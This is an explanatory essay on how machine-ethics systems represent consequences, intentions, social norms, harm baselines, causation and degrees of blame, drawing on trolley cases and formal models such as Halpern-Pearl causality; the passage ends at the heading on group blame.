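# How machines can represent consequences, intentions and social sanctions in moral judgement

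## What a machine must represent to judge an action

To make a moral judgement is to evaluate an action, or the agent who performed it, as right or wrong, excusable or blameworthy. Machine ethics is the field that tries to enable computers and robots to do this. Designers must decide what information about an action a system will represent, and three kinds recur: the action's consequences, the agent's intentions, and other people's approval or punishment.

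Consequences, intentions and social sanctions can support different judgements of the same act. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, give the example of Sharon, who leaves a shop with a T-shirt she has not paid for. In one version she is homeless and needs a shirt. In another she tried the shirt on and forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room. The shop loses a shirt either way, so a judgement based only on outcome would treat the forgetful Sharon like a thief, while one based on intention would clear her of stealing. Her neighbours might excuse her in one society and punish her as a thief in another. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* compared eight traditional small-scale societies with two Western ones and found that the weight people give to intentions varies a great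 deal, and that in some cases intentions play no role at all.

### Three inputs

A machine needs a causal model and a utility function to represent consequences. A causal model is a set of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others. For Sharon, the variables might be whether she checks what she is wearing, whether she leaves in the shirt, and whether the shop loses stock. A program can change one variable and recompute the rest to work out what would have happened if she had looked in the mirror. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. Without it, the program can predict the missing shirt but has no basis for counting it as a loss. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes an early program called Jeremy that gets these numbers from its user. For every action and every person affected, the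 user enters a rough amount of pleasure or displeasure and how likely it is. Jeremy then returns the action with the greatest net pleasure.

Intention concerns which of those consequences the agent was after. An intended effect is one the agent acts to bring about, for its own sake or as a means to something else. A side effect is one the agent foresees but does not act for. When Sharon forgets she is wearing the shirt, leaving with it is neither, because she did not foresee it. Observers have to infer intentions, often from very little. According to Malle and Scheutz, about 75 per cent of people call taking the shirt without paying intentional when they are told nothing else. People become sure it was theft if they learn that she "needed a shirt", and sure it was not if they learn that she "forgot to take it off". A machine would have to start with a similarly strong presumption that the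 act was intentional and revise it just as readily.

The remaining input is the community's norms and sanctions. A social norm is a shared pattern of approval and disapproval of behaviour in a group. According to Voiklis and Malle, an instruction is a norm rather than a mere habit or goal when enough people in the community follow it and enough of them expect and demand that others follow it, sometimes with sanctions. A social sanction is an act that expresses approval or disapproval, such as a reproach, exclusion, a fine or praise. A machine must represent norms and sanctions separately because a norm can hold where sanctions are rare. In research that Malle (2021) reviews in *Moral Judgments*, fewer than 15 per cent of people spoke up when a stranger dropped litter and asked the stranger to pick it up. A machine that treated the lack of reproach as approval would wrongly infer that most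 people approve of littering.

### Four outputs

The term "moral judgement" is also used loosely for several kinds of output. Researchers have measured it by asking whether an act is bad, forbidden, permissible or wrong, whether the agent should do it, and how much blame or punishment the agent deserves. Malle argues that these questions prompt different judgements with different objects. Four of these judgements matter for computational models.

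| Output | What it evaluates | What it mainly draws on | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | An intentional act, usually before anyone performs it | The act and the norms that cover it | Yes or no |
| Wrongness | An intentional act already performed | The act and the agent's mental states, including reasons | Mostly yes or no |
| Blame | The agent, for an intentional act or an unintended outcome | Outcome, causation, intention, reasons, and whether the agent could and should have prevented the outcome | A degree |
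| Deserved punishment | The agent | Blame, and with it the outcome, the act and the mental states | A kind and amount of penalty |

Malle places the quick sense that something is good or bad before all of these, as a simpler reaction. He sets punishment slightly apart because people base their recommendations of punishment on their judgements of blame. Blame is an output of moral judgement when it is a private assessment, but once somebody voices it to the offender it becomes a sanction, which another observer or a machine can take as input.

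Some apparent disagreements between models arise because the models produce different kinds of output. One program may classify the forgetful Sharon as having done nothing wrong, while another may assign her slight blame for not checking what she was wearing. Both can be correct, because carelessness affects blame even without wrongful intention. In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude that people make a similar distinction, judging wrongness by mental states but blame and punishment by outcomes as well. Before comparing two models, one therefore has to check which kind of judgement each produces.

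### The side-track case and the loop case

Much of the work on machine moral judgement uses two cases from Thomson (1985), *The Trolley Problem*, which developed an earlier puzzle by Philippa Foot. In the side-track case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the loop case, the side track rejoins the main track, so the diverted trolley would reach the five from the other end if the one person on the loop were not heavy enough to stop it. If the bystander throws the switch, the five survive because the trolley hits that person.

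If each death counts as −1, throwing the switch scores −1 and leaving it alone scores −5 in both cases, so a machine that considers only the number of deaths must give both the same verdict. To distinguish them, it must represent how the one death is connected to the rescue. Under a test Thomson proposes, the bystander uses the one person to save the five only if the rescue would have failed had that person gone out of existence just before the bystander acted. A machine can run this test with a causal model by removing the one person, keeping the switch thrown and recomputing what happens. The five still live in the side-track case, but in the loop case the trolley comes round and kills them.

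Thomson also considered a third case, in which a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for organs. Everyone she asked said that the surgeon may not operate. The surgeon needs the one person to save the five, but so does the bystander in the loop case, and Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch because an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference. She took this as a sign that the test of whether the agent needs the one person was too simple an account of the agent's means. Some people do feel more discomfort about the loop case than about the version without the loop. Whichever view one takes, comparing the two is useful to modellers because the number of deaths stays fixed while the part that one death plays varies.

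The side-track case also gives some evidence that the outputs in the table are distinct. In a 2015 study that Malle reports, 65 per cent of participants said that switching the trolley was permissible. Other participants learned what the person at the switch had decided and said whether the decision was morally wrong. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent should have called switching wrong, but 49 per cent did, while 15 per cent called it wrong to leave the switch alone. People also gave different reasons for the two kinds of verdict. They mostly cited good or bad consequences to defend verdicts of permissibility, and more often cited norms and mental states to defend verdicts of wrongness.

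Malle also reports two studies that weaken this evidence, in which ratings for words such as "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" came out much the same. Both studies asked about acts already performed and used graded scales, which he thinks may have led participants to treat every question alike. That is plausible, but nobody had yet run the full comparison that would settle it. The case for treating blame separately is stronger. Across studies that measured several judgements, outcomes affected judgements of blame more than judgements of wrongness or permissibility. Ordinary usage also supports the distinction. People ask how much blame someone deserves for what happened, but Malle found no instance of anyone asking "how wrong was what happened" in a one-billion-word collection of American English.

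### Describing and prescribing, judging and choosing

When the public splits 65 to 35 on a moral question, how a machine should treat that split depends on its purpose. A descriptive model aims to reproduce human judgement, so it succeeds if it predicts the split and the reasons behind it. A prescriptive model specifies how a machine ought to judge, so its verdict may match the minority view without being wrong. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, ask for both kinds of theory to be written as algorithms that turn a specified input into a precise verdict or decision, so that work on either can inform the other.

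Their example is matching donated kidneys to patients. A prescriptive rule, to give kidneys to as many people as possible, often leaves several equally good allocations that favour different patients. Designers might break the tie with a descriptive finding about which features of patients, such as age or critical condition, laypeople think relevant. If the resulting program gave priority to patients in better general health, it could work against poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses because they are poor. The designers would then have to revise the rule, even though part of it came from popular opinion.

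Delphi is a language model from 2021 that answers free-form questions about everyday conduct. Its makers trained it on a large collection of human moral judgements and reported that its answers agreed closely with people's. Zhong and colleagues recount critics' objections that a model of what people think does not show what anyone should do, and that automating the answers discourages debate about them. Critics could accept that Delphi describes people's judgements accurately and still object to using its answers as advice.

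Malle and Scheutz treat judging somebody else's act and choosing one's own as different abilities. They point out that an agent can have one without the other, as when young children notice many violations of norms but still have trouble fitting norms into their own plans. In studies that Malle cites, adults also respond differently when asked "would you do it?" instead of "is it permissible?"

When a machine judges Sharon, the outcome has already happened, but the machine must infer her intention. When it plans its own act, it must predict the outcome and other people's reactions, but it can inspect its own goal, at least if it stores goals explicitly. *Computational Approaches to Morality* (2023), a handbook chapter, finds that most computational work has been on moral decision making and much less on judgement, partly because judgement depends on causal and counterfactual reasoning and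 on inferring what others think. Sanctions have received even less attention.

### The main approaches

Researchers commonly take three broad approaches. In the oldest, programmers write moral principles in a formal logic, and an automated reasoner works out which acts or whole plans of action the principles allow. People can inspect each step of the reasoning, but somebody must encode every relevant fact by hand, which is manageable for a trolley problem with two tracks and much harder for a hospital ward.

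A second approach comes from cognitive science and treats moral judgement as a computation that people already perform. Awad and colleagues take David Marr's work on vision as their precedent. Marr explained seeing as a process that turns one kind of information into another, and did so precisely enough for engineers to program it. Models in this tradition use probabilities because an observer has to infer a person's likely aim from a visible act.

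The most recent approach trains a system on human text, choices or feedback. Delphi is one example, and other systems use data from the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected over 40 million decisions about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, designers can add extra reward for behaviour that matches a pattern drawn from human feedback. Such systems can respond to situations that nobody anticipated. But they seldom represent consequence, intention and sanction as separate quantities, so it is hard to tell which of them produced a given verdict. Delphi's users also found that rewording a question could change the system's answer.

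Zhong and colleagues sort the field slightly differently, into top-down systems that start from a moral theory, bottom-up systems that learn from examples, and hybrids. About 70 per cent of the work they cover that relies on rules or consequences is top-down, and about 80 per cent of the work that relies on datasets is bottom-up. Nearly half of the top-down papers contain no evaluation. Instead, they often work through one or two dilemmas, which shows that the formalism can express those cases but gives little idea of how it would perform on others. Most bottom-up papers do include tests, usually of agreement with human opinion. The field has no standard measure, so a proof that a robot obeys its rule cannot be compared with a percentage of agreement with survey respondents.

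The survey concentrates on single agents and only touches on groups of agents that sanction one another. It also finds that many systems don't clearly distinguish ethical principles, social norms and laws. A program can represent "do no harm" and "shake hands when you meet someone" as the same kind of rule, although most people would regard breaking them very differently. If a machine represents both only as rules people disapprove of breaking, it leaves out why they disapprove.

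## Representing consequences

People often disapprove of an act because of what it does to somebody. Designers of a program that evaluates acts by their consequences must decide which outcomes to include, whose welfare counts and how to add it up, how to handle uncertainty, how far ahead to compute, and what to compare the result with. Any of these choices can reverse a verdict, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

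### Which outcomes, and for whom

The simplest model of the side-track case has one outcome variable, the number of deaths. It leaves out injuries, the families' grief and whatever throwing the switch does to the bystander, so none of these can affect its verdict.

The list of available actions matters as much as the list of outcomes. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Handing control to the driver, Bob, takes ten seconds, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. If the model contains only two actions, hitting the fence and carrying on, hitting the fence is the better choice. Bob objects that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he is right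 that he could have swerved, hitting the fence is no longer the best choice.

Writing such lists by hand is slow, but language models can draft them. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decides whether a chatbot should answer a prompt. A language model lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of those actions, with rough labels for how likely, severe and immediate each effect is. For a question about what set off the Rwandan genocide, the list includes the user, survivors and their families, and historians. On average the models listed more than ten affected parties per prompt, three to ten actions for each party and three to seven effects for each action, so one question can easily produce a hundred effects. Because the counts varied between language models, Li and colleagues pooled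 the output of five. Pooling makes omissions less likely, but the combined list will still lack any effect that all five missed.

### Scoring and adding up welfare

The usual next step is to give each person's outcome a number and add the numbers. Suppose two policies both do one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, while the other harms only members of a poor minority. The two policies get the same total, although most people would judge them very differently.

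To separate them, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes naming in advance the groups that should not bear a disproportionate share of the harm. The program adds a penalty to the total whenever the average harm in one of those groups exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. The designer must choose the groups, the penalty and the margin.

A plain sum also implies that enough moderate headaches outweigh one premature death, however little each headache counts. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating the one person who dies as a group that bears a disproportionate share of the harm. A large enough penalty for that disproportion makes the death outweigh any given number of headaches, but if the penalty is fixed, a still larger number would outweigh the death.

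### Uncertainty

When a program does not know which outcome an act will produce, the standard approach is to weight each outcome's utility by its probability. The result is the act's expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. In the side-track case as Thomson describes it, each action leads to one outcome with probability 1, so the expected utilities are still −1 for throwing the switch and −5 for leaving it. A program that maximises expected utility therefore throws the switch.

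Suppose the five might hear the trolley and jump clear, while the one person on the side track cannot. If the chance that the five fail to escape is 40 per cent, leaving the switch alone scores 0.4 × (−5) = −2, so throwing it, which scores −1, is still better. The two options score the same at 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, leaving the switch alone scores −0.5 and is better.

A more cautious rule is to ignore the probabilities and pick the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A machine following this rule would throw the switch even at 10 per cent, because one death is better than five. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the two rules take about the same computing time, so a designer has no reason to prefer either for efficiency.

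Expected utility can also conflict with how people treat small risks. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves that risk. They assign a utility of −1,000,000 to a fatal crash, 1 to a prompt arrival and 0.9 to a slightly late one. Expected utility is about 0 at the limit and about 0.4 at the slower speed, yet most people would want a car that drives at the limit. A program can reproduce that preference by treating very small probabilities as zero, but it may not be right to do so, since people misjudge small risks in both directions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which led to more deaths overall.

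### How far ahead to compute

An act's effects continue after the first outcome, and no program can follow all of them. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) treat including more parties and looking further ahead as competing uses of one computing budget. They represent the situation as a graph. Each node is a person, group or other entity whose condition matters morally, and an edge joins two nodes when the state or treatment of one can directly affect the other. The breadth of a model is its number of nodes plus its number of edges. Its depth, H, is the planning horizon, the number of time steps over which it computes consequences.

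The program scores a plan by adding up welfare at each step and giving later steps less weight:

U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + … + γᴴU(s_H)

U(sₜ) is the total welfare in the graph at step t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a harm ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same harm now.

Suppose an act yields a benefit of 5 now and a harm of 1 at each of the next ten steps, and the discount factor is 0.9. A program that looks three steps ahead subtracts 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 from 5, gets about +2.6 and recommends the act. A program that looks ten steps ahead subtracts about 5.9, gets about −0.9 and rejects it. The verdict changes when the program looks at least eight steps ahead. A lower discount factor can have the same effect as a short horizon. At 0.8, the act scores about +1.4 even over all ten steps.

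Kanwal and colleagues call the loss from such simplifications regret. It is the value of the best plan minus the value of the plan the simplified model selects, both measured on the full graph with no limit on the horizon. If the alternative to the act above is to do nothing, which scores 0, the program that looks three steps ahead has a regret of about 0.9.

The paper's own worked example is content moderation on a small network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. Penalising an account reduces polarisation at once but creates resentment, which spreads and fades slowly. Scores closer to zero are better.

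| Steps ahead | Penalise the extremists only | Penalise the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Penalising the connector looks better over two steps because it cuts the extremists off from the moderates. After ten steps, however, the connector's resentment has reached everyone, and penalising the extremists alone would have been better. A program that looks only two steps ahead therefore has a regret of about 0.32.

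Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the model merges the two extremists and the connector into one group, it has to treat all three alike, so it cannot select the better plan, however far ahead it looks. Merging only the extremists does not cause this loss, because the best plan treats them alike.

A program must trade breadth against depth because simulating a plan takes computation for every node and edge at every step. In the simplest model of this computation, doubling the breadth roughly halves the number of steps the program can simulate. Kanwal and colleagues infer that two people with the same values can still disagree, because one considers more parties and the other traces effects further. That is plausible, but their network is an illustration with chosen parameters, and they assume that the program already has the true welfare function and an accurate model of how the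 network behaves. A designer without these cannot calculate the regret.

### When a bad outcome is a harm

A utility measures how good an outcome is for someone, but to judge whether an act harmed that person, a program also needs a baseline. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms people if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that compares the act with a default action that the modeller specifies. For each way things might have gone, the formula takes the amount by which the person's utility would have been higher under the default, or zero if it would not have been higher. The harm is the average of these amounts.

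Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so they have equal expected utility if only survival counts. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without treatment, so it harms 10 per cent of all patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors consistently prefer treatment 1.

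To build in this preference, they subtract λ times the expected harm from expected utility, so a larger λ makes the program more averse to causing harm. When they applied the method to trial data on the drug aripiprazole, they found that a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's benefit by only 2 per cent. They also prove that a program that scores outcomes without considering what would have happened otherwise will choose needlessly harmful acts after certain changes in its environment, even if its designers retrain it in the new environment.

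The penalty does not solve the trolley cases, though. If leaving the switch alone is the default and harm is added up person by person, throwing the switch harms one person by 1 and scores −1 − λ, while leaving it alone scores −5. The program therefore throws the switch if λ is below 4. But the loop case has the same numbers, and so does Thomson's case of the surgeon who could cut up one visitor to save five patients. No value of λ allows the bystander to throw the switch and also forbids the surgeon to operate.

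Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. They define an act as harming someone if it leaves that person below the default utility and if doing it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs. But Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is having none and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would include them and Batman would have harmed him. A customer who leaves no tip likewise harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where waiters do not expect one. The causal structure and the utilities can be the same in both countries, but the default differs because it comes from a social norm.

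Changing the default can also change what a program recommends. A patient might have to choose between staying on a medication that keeps the illness stable and having an operation that offers a complete cure but carries a small risk of death. Beckers and colleagues show that minimising expected harm favours the operation if the default is full health, and the medication if the default is the patient's present condition.

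They also claim that their approach gives the right answer about the surgeon. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, operating harms the visitor and refusing harms nobody. This works only if the five patients' default includes dying of their illness. If their default were survival, refusal would harm five people under the definition.

The two groups also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and take being cured as the default, so they find that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The 16 per cent are those who die on treatment 1 but would have survived on treatment 2. They object that if the default is to give no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues can avoid this result by making treatment 1 the default whenever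 a doctor has a duty to give it. They reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against an untreated group, and that a patient whom a better drug would have saved has missed a benefit.

Richens and colleagues also give a counterexample in which Alice steals money from Bob and Eve then gives him the same amount. Bob ends up no worse off than he expected, so if the default utility is what he expected, Alice's theft does not count as a harm. Their own account can count the theft as a harm, but only if the modeller sets the program to ignore the theft's effect through Eve's gift. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no rule for deciding which effects to ignore.

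Both accounts match ordinary judgement in most of these examples once someone has chosen a suitable baseline, but neither offers a general method for choosing it. A baseline of no treatment seems better for measuring a drug's side effects, but too lenient for judging a doctor's choice between available drugs.

### Are consequences the easy part?

Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that judging actions by their consequences suits machines because a program can calculate consequences and "there is always an unambiguous right action". A program that follows several duties may return no answer when the duties conflict, but one that ranks outcomes on a single scale can always return the best outcome, apart from ties.

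A program can find the best act quickly if it is given the value of each act, because it only has to go down the list. The task becomes harder when acts can combine. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* shows that four possible acts give 15 combinations, or 64 if their order matters. By the same formulas, 20 acts give about a million combinations, or more than six billion billion if their order matters.

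Predicting the outcomes is harder still. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The paper's example traces a runaway trolley back to stressed train operators, rain and a public holiday. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general.

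These results concern the worst case, and computation is easy in a network with few variables or a simple chain of causes. Beckers and colleagues, whose definition of harm is also intractable in general, expect most practical models to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their simple drug model allows a continuous range of doses. The results do not show that consequences are harder to compute than intentions, because inferring a person's goal with a general Bayesian network has the same worst-case difficulty.

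Della Foresta responds to the objection that a machine would need to know almost everything by arguing that it only has to do as well as a person, and that people manage with rules of thumb. A machine could favour its immediate surroundings and heavily discount distant effects. This makes the calculation feasible, but it could also lead the machine to approve the act that yields 5 now and loses 1 at each of ten steps, which it would otherwise reject. The program still returns an unambiguous answer, but that answer may be wrong by its own standard of value.

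Even with faster computers, someone would have to decide how to set the utilities. Li and colleagues set them from data, fitting 28 weights so that their system's scores matched the "harmful" or "benign" labels on 500 prompts. The system classified prompts better than the moderation tools they compared it with, averaging 0.81 on a standard accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, while the others stayed below 0.72. In the fitted weights, a benefit counts about 7.6 per cent as much as a harm, and unlikely effects and minor harms count for almost nothing. Defamation has the largest weight of any category, ahead of harm to children. Few people would defend that ranking of harms as a moral view. The weights are the ones that best reproduced the labels in one synthetic dataset, although anyone who objects to them can at least read and change them.

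## Tying an outcome to an agent: causation and degree of blame

A death can be a very bad outcome without anyone being responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives the examples of a train that hits a car crossing the tracks illegally and a hotel guest who turns on a light and sets off a short circuit. The conductor and the guest both help to cause the damage, but neither is responsible, because neither could have known what would happen. So besides the utility of the outcome, a program that judges agents must represent whether the act caused the outcome and whether the agent could have expected a different act to make it less likely. Responsibility can also differ from blame. In the psychological theories that *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises, mitigating circumstances can reduce an agent's blame while the agent remains responsible.

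### Structural equations and interventions

A structural causal model has two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables stand for background conditions that the model takes as given, and endogenous variables get their values from equations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, model the side-track case with an action variable A, which is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 otherwise, and two outcome variables:

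O₁ = 1 − A (1 if the five die)

O₂ = A (1 if the one person dies)

Each equation works in one direction, so changing A changes O₂, but changing O₂ does not change A. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, a program performs an intervention, which replaces that variable's equation with a fixed value. If the agent pulled the lever, setting A to 0 gives O₁ = 1 and O₂ = 0, so the five would have died and the one would have lived.

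Lawyers use the same kind of comparison in the "but for" test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The test works for the lever, but it fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Under the "but for" test, her throw was not a cause, though it plainly was.

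Halpern's model has variables for whether each child throws, whether each rock hits the intact bottle and whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. The table gives the results of several interventions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Intervention | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
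|---|---|---|---|
| None (both throw) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and "Billy's rock hits" stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### The Halpern-Pearl test

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more refined test in 2001, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

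1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing the event prevents the outcome while those variables keep the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

Suzy's throw passes because Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If the program holds that fact fixed and removes her throw, the bottle survives. Billy's throw fails because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, whichever facts the program holds fixed. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

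The result depends on including the variables for the hits. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and only the two throws together count as a cause under the test.

The test also has counterexamples. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The 2001 version made A's loading a cause of the death, because it allowed the program to consider a case where B had fired and C had not. The 2015 version avoids this, since it only lets the program hold other variables at their actual values. Beckers then changes the example so that C shoots only because B does not. Now the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, but neither change alone would have saved him. The 2015 version therefore makes A's loading part of a cause, although A's gun still played no part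 in the death. Beckers prefers a definition under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary member of a set of actual events sufficient for the outcome.

Other examples suggest that equations alone are not enough to identify causes. In one, an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the intended victim survives. Early versions of the test counted the antidote as a cause of the survival. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) addresses such problems by adding information about what normally happens, so that a program can disregard scenarios that are too abnormal.

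The definition of causation remains in dispute. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions the most influential account, but *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) counts seven rival definitions from a single pair of authors. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of blame can work with a different definition, because they keep causation as a separate component and allow designers to substitute another counterfactual test.

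### Degree of blameworthiness

Whether an act caused an outcome depends on what actually happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends on what the agent could expect beforehand. To calculate it for an act a and a bad outcome, a program takes each alternative act a′ in turn and works out how much less likely the outcome would have been:

δ = P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)

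If the alternative would not have made the outcome less likely, δ is 0. The program then reduces δ according to how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, for instance in effort, time, distress or danger:

blame relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is 0 if a′ costs no more than a. N, which is larger than the cost of any available act, sets how much costs matter. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

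In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth person's risk of death falls from 1 to 0.2. An agent who does nothing is not blameworthy for the five deaths, because no available act would have prevented them. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and this is the degree of blameworthiness if pulling the lever costs no more than doing nothing. If pulling it costs 4 more and N is 10, the degree is 0.8 × (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.48. Suppose the agent could also have halved the sixth person's risk by shouting a warning, at no cost. The degree then rises to 0.5, because that alternative gives a higher value than the lever does.

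The degree of blame does not measure how bad the outcome was. In the side-track case, an agent who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death. An agent who could have pulled it without losing anything, but did not, is fully blameworthy for the five. Both score 1, so a program that compared only these scores could not choose between the options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that many people would call this score responsibility and would not blame the agent who saved five. They define intention separately and leave open how to combine it with the degree of blame.

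### Whose probabilities, which costs, which alternatives

The formula accepts any probability distribution, and the choice of distribution determines how it treats negligence. Drunk drivers may sincerely believe that they are unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor who has not read a drug's warnings may believe just as sincerely that it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. Suppose the warnings put the patient's risk of death at 30 per cent with the drug and 5 per cent without it. The doctor believed the drug made no difference to the risk, so the degree of blameworthiness under those beliefs is 0. It is 0.25 under the beliefs the doctor should have had, if withholding the drug has no drawback. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend using the beliefs the agent should have had in such cases.

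The same choice can explain why Sharon, who forgot that she was wearing the shop's T-shirt, may deserve slight blame. She saw almost no risk in leaving without checking, but a careful shopper would have seen some, and checking takes very little effort. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar division between models of liability based on what the agent actually knew and those based on what the agent could reasonably have foreseen. Somebody still has to decide what a reasonable agent would have believed, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect people to disagree about it.

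The formula includes costs because people rarely blame someone for refusing an extreme sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, yet few people would blame Bob for doing nothing. How much the cost excuses him depends on N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect to vary with the situation. In the example of the sixth person, where the extra cost is 4, the degree of blame is 0.16 if N is 5, 0.48 if N is 10 and about 0.77 if N is 100. A designer can get any value between 0 and 0.8 by choosing N, so scores calculated with different values of N are not comparable.

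Blame depends just as much on which alternatives the model includes. Adding an emergency brake that would have stopped the trolley with no downside raises the agent's blame for the five deaths from 0 to 1.

A harder problem arises when no alternative would have prevented the outcome. In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he didn't use poison. Under the Halpern-Pearl test, the poisoning is a cause of Smith's death. But if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0, even though he meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and point out that such certainty is unrealistic.

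If each member of a ten-person firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, none of them changes the probability of death, so a test based only on that probability holds nobody responsible. Beckers rejects this result and adds a second test for acts that make no difference to the probability of the outcome. Under this test, an agent is responsible if another act would have lowered the probability of *causing* the outcome without making the outcome more likely. He defines the degree of responsibility as the difference in the probability of the outcome plus α times the difference in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight that the designer chooses. A shooter who is sure that his bullet will be one of the causes then scores α instead of 0.

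Beckers gives the probability of causing an outcome only this secondary role because it can mislead. In his example, a bomb has two switches, and an assassin at one of them thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague will turn on the other switch and set it off. Turning on his own switch makes the explosion certain but, because of the bomb's wiring, lowers the probability that his choice causes it from 0.6 to 0.4. A program that used only this probability would judge him blameless.

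### Praise

The blame formula gives strange results for good outcomes. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, the formula would give Bob full praise, because doing nothing raised Tom's chance of survival by 1 compared with shooting him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default, usually doing nothing or doing what people expect.

Cost excuses an agent who fails to prevent harm, but it also makes a good act more praiseworthy, as when someone risks their life for a stranger. The agent gets less credit for the extra effort if a less costly act would have achieved the good outcome just as well, and no praise for an outcome they did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner meant to keep the value at or below 1, but their printed formula can exceed 1 for costly acts. They note that other functions that rise towards 1 with cost would also work.

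### Blame in groups

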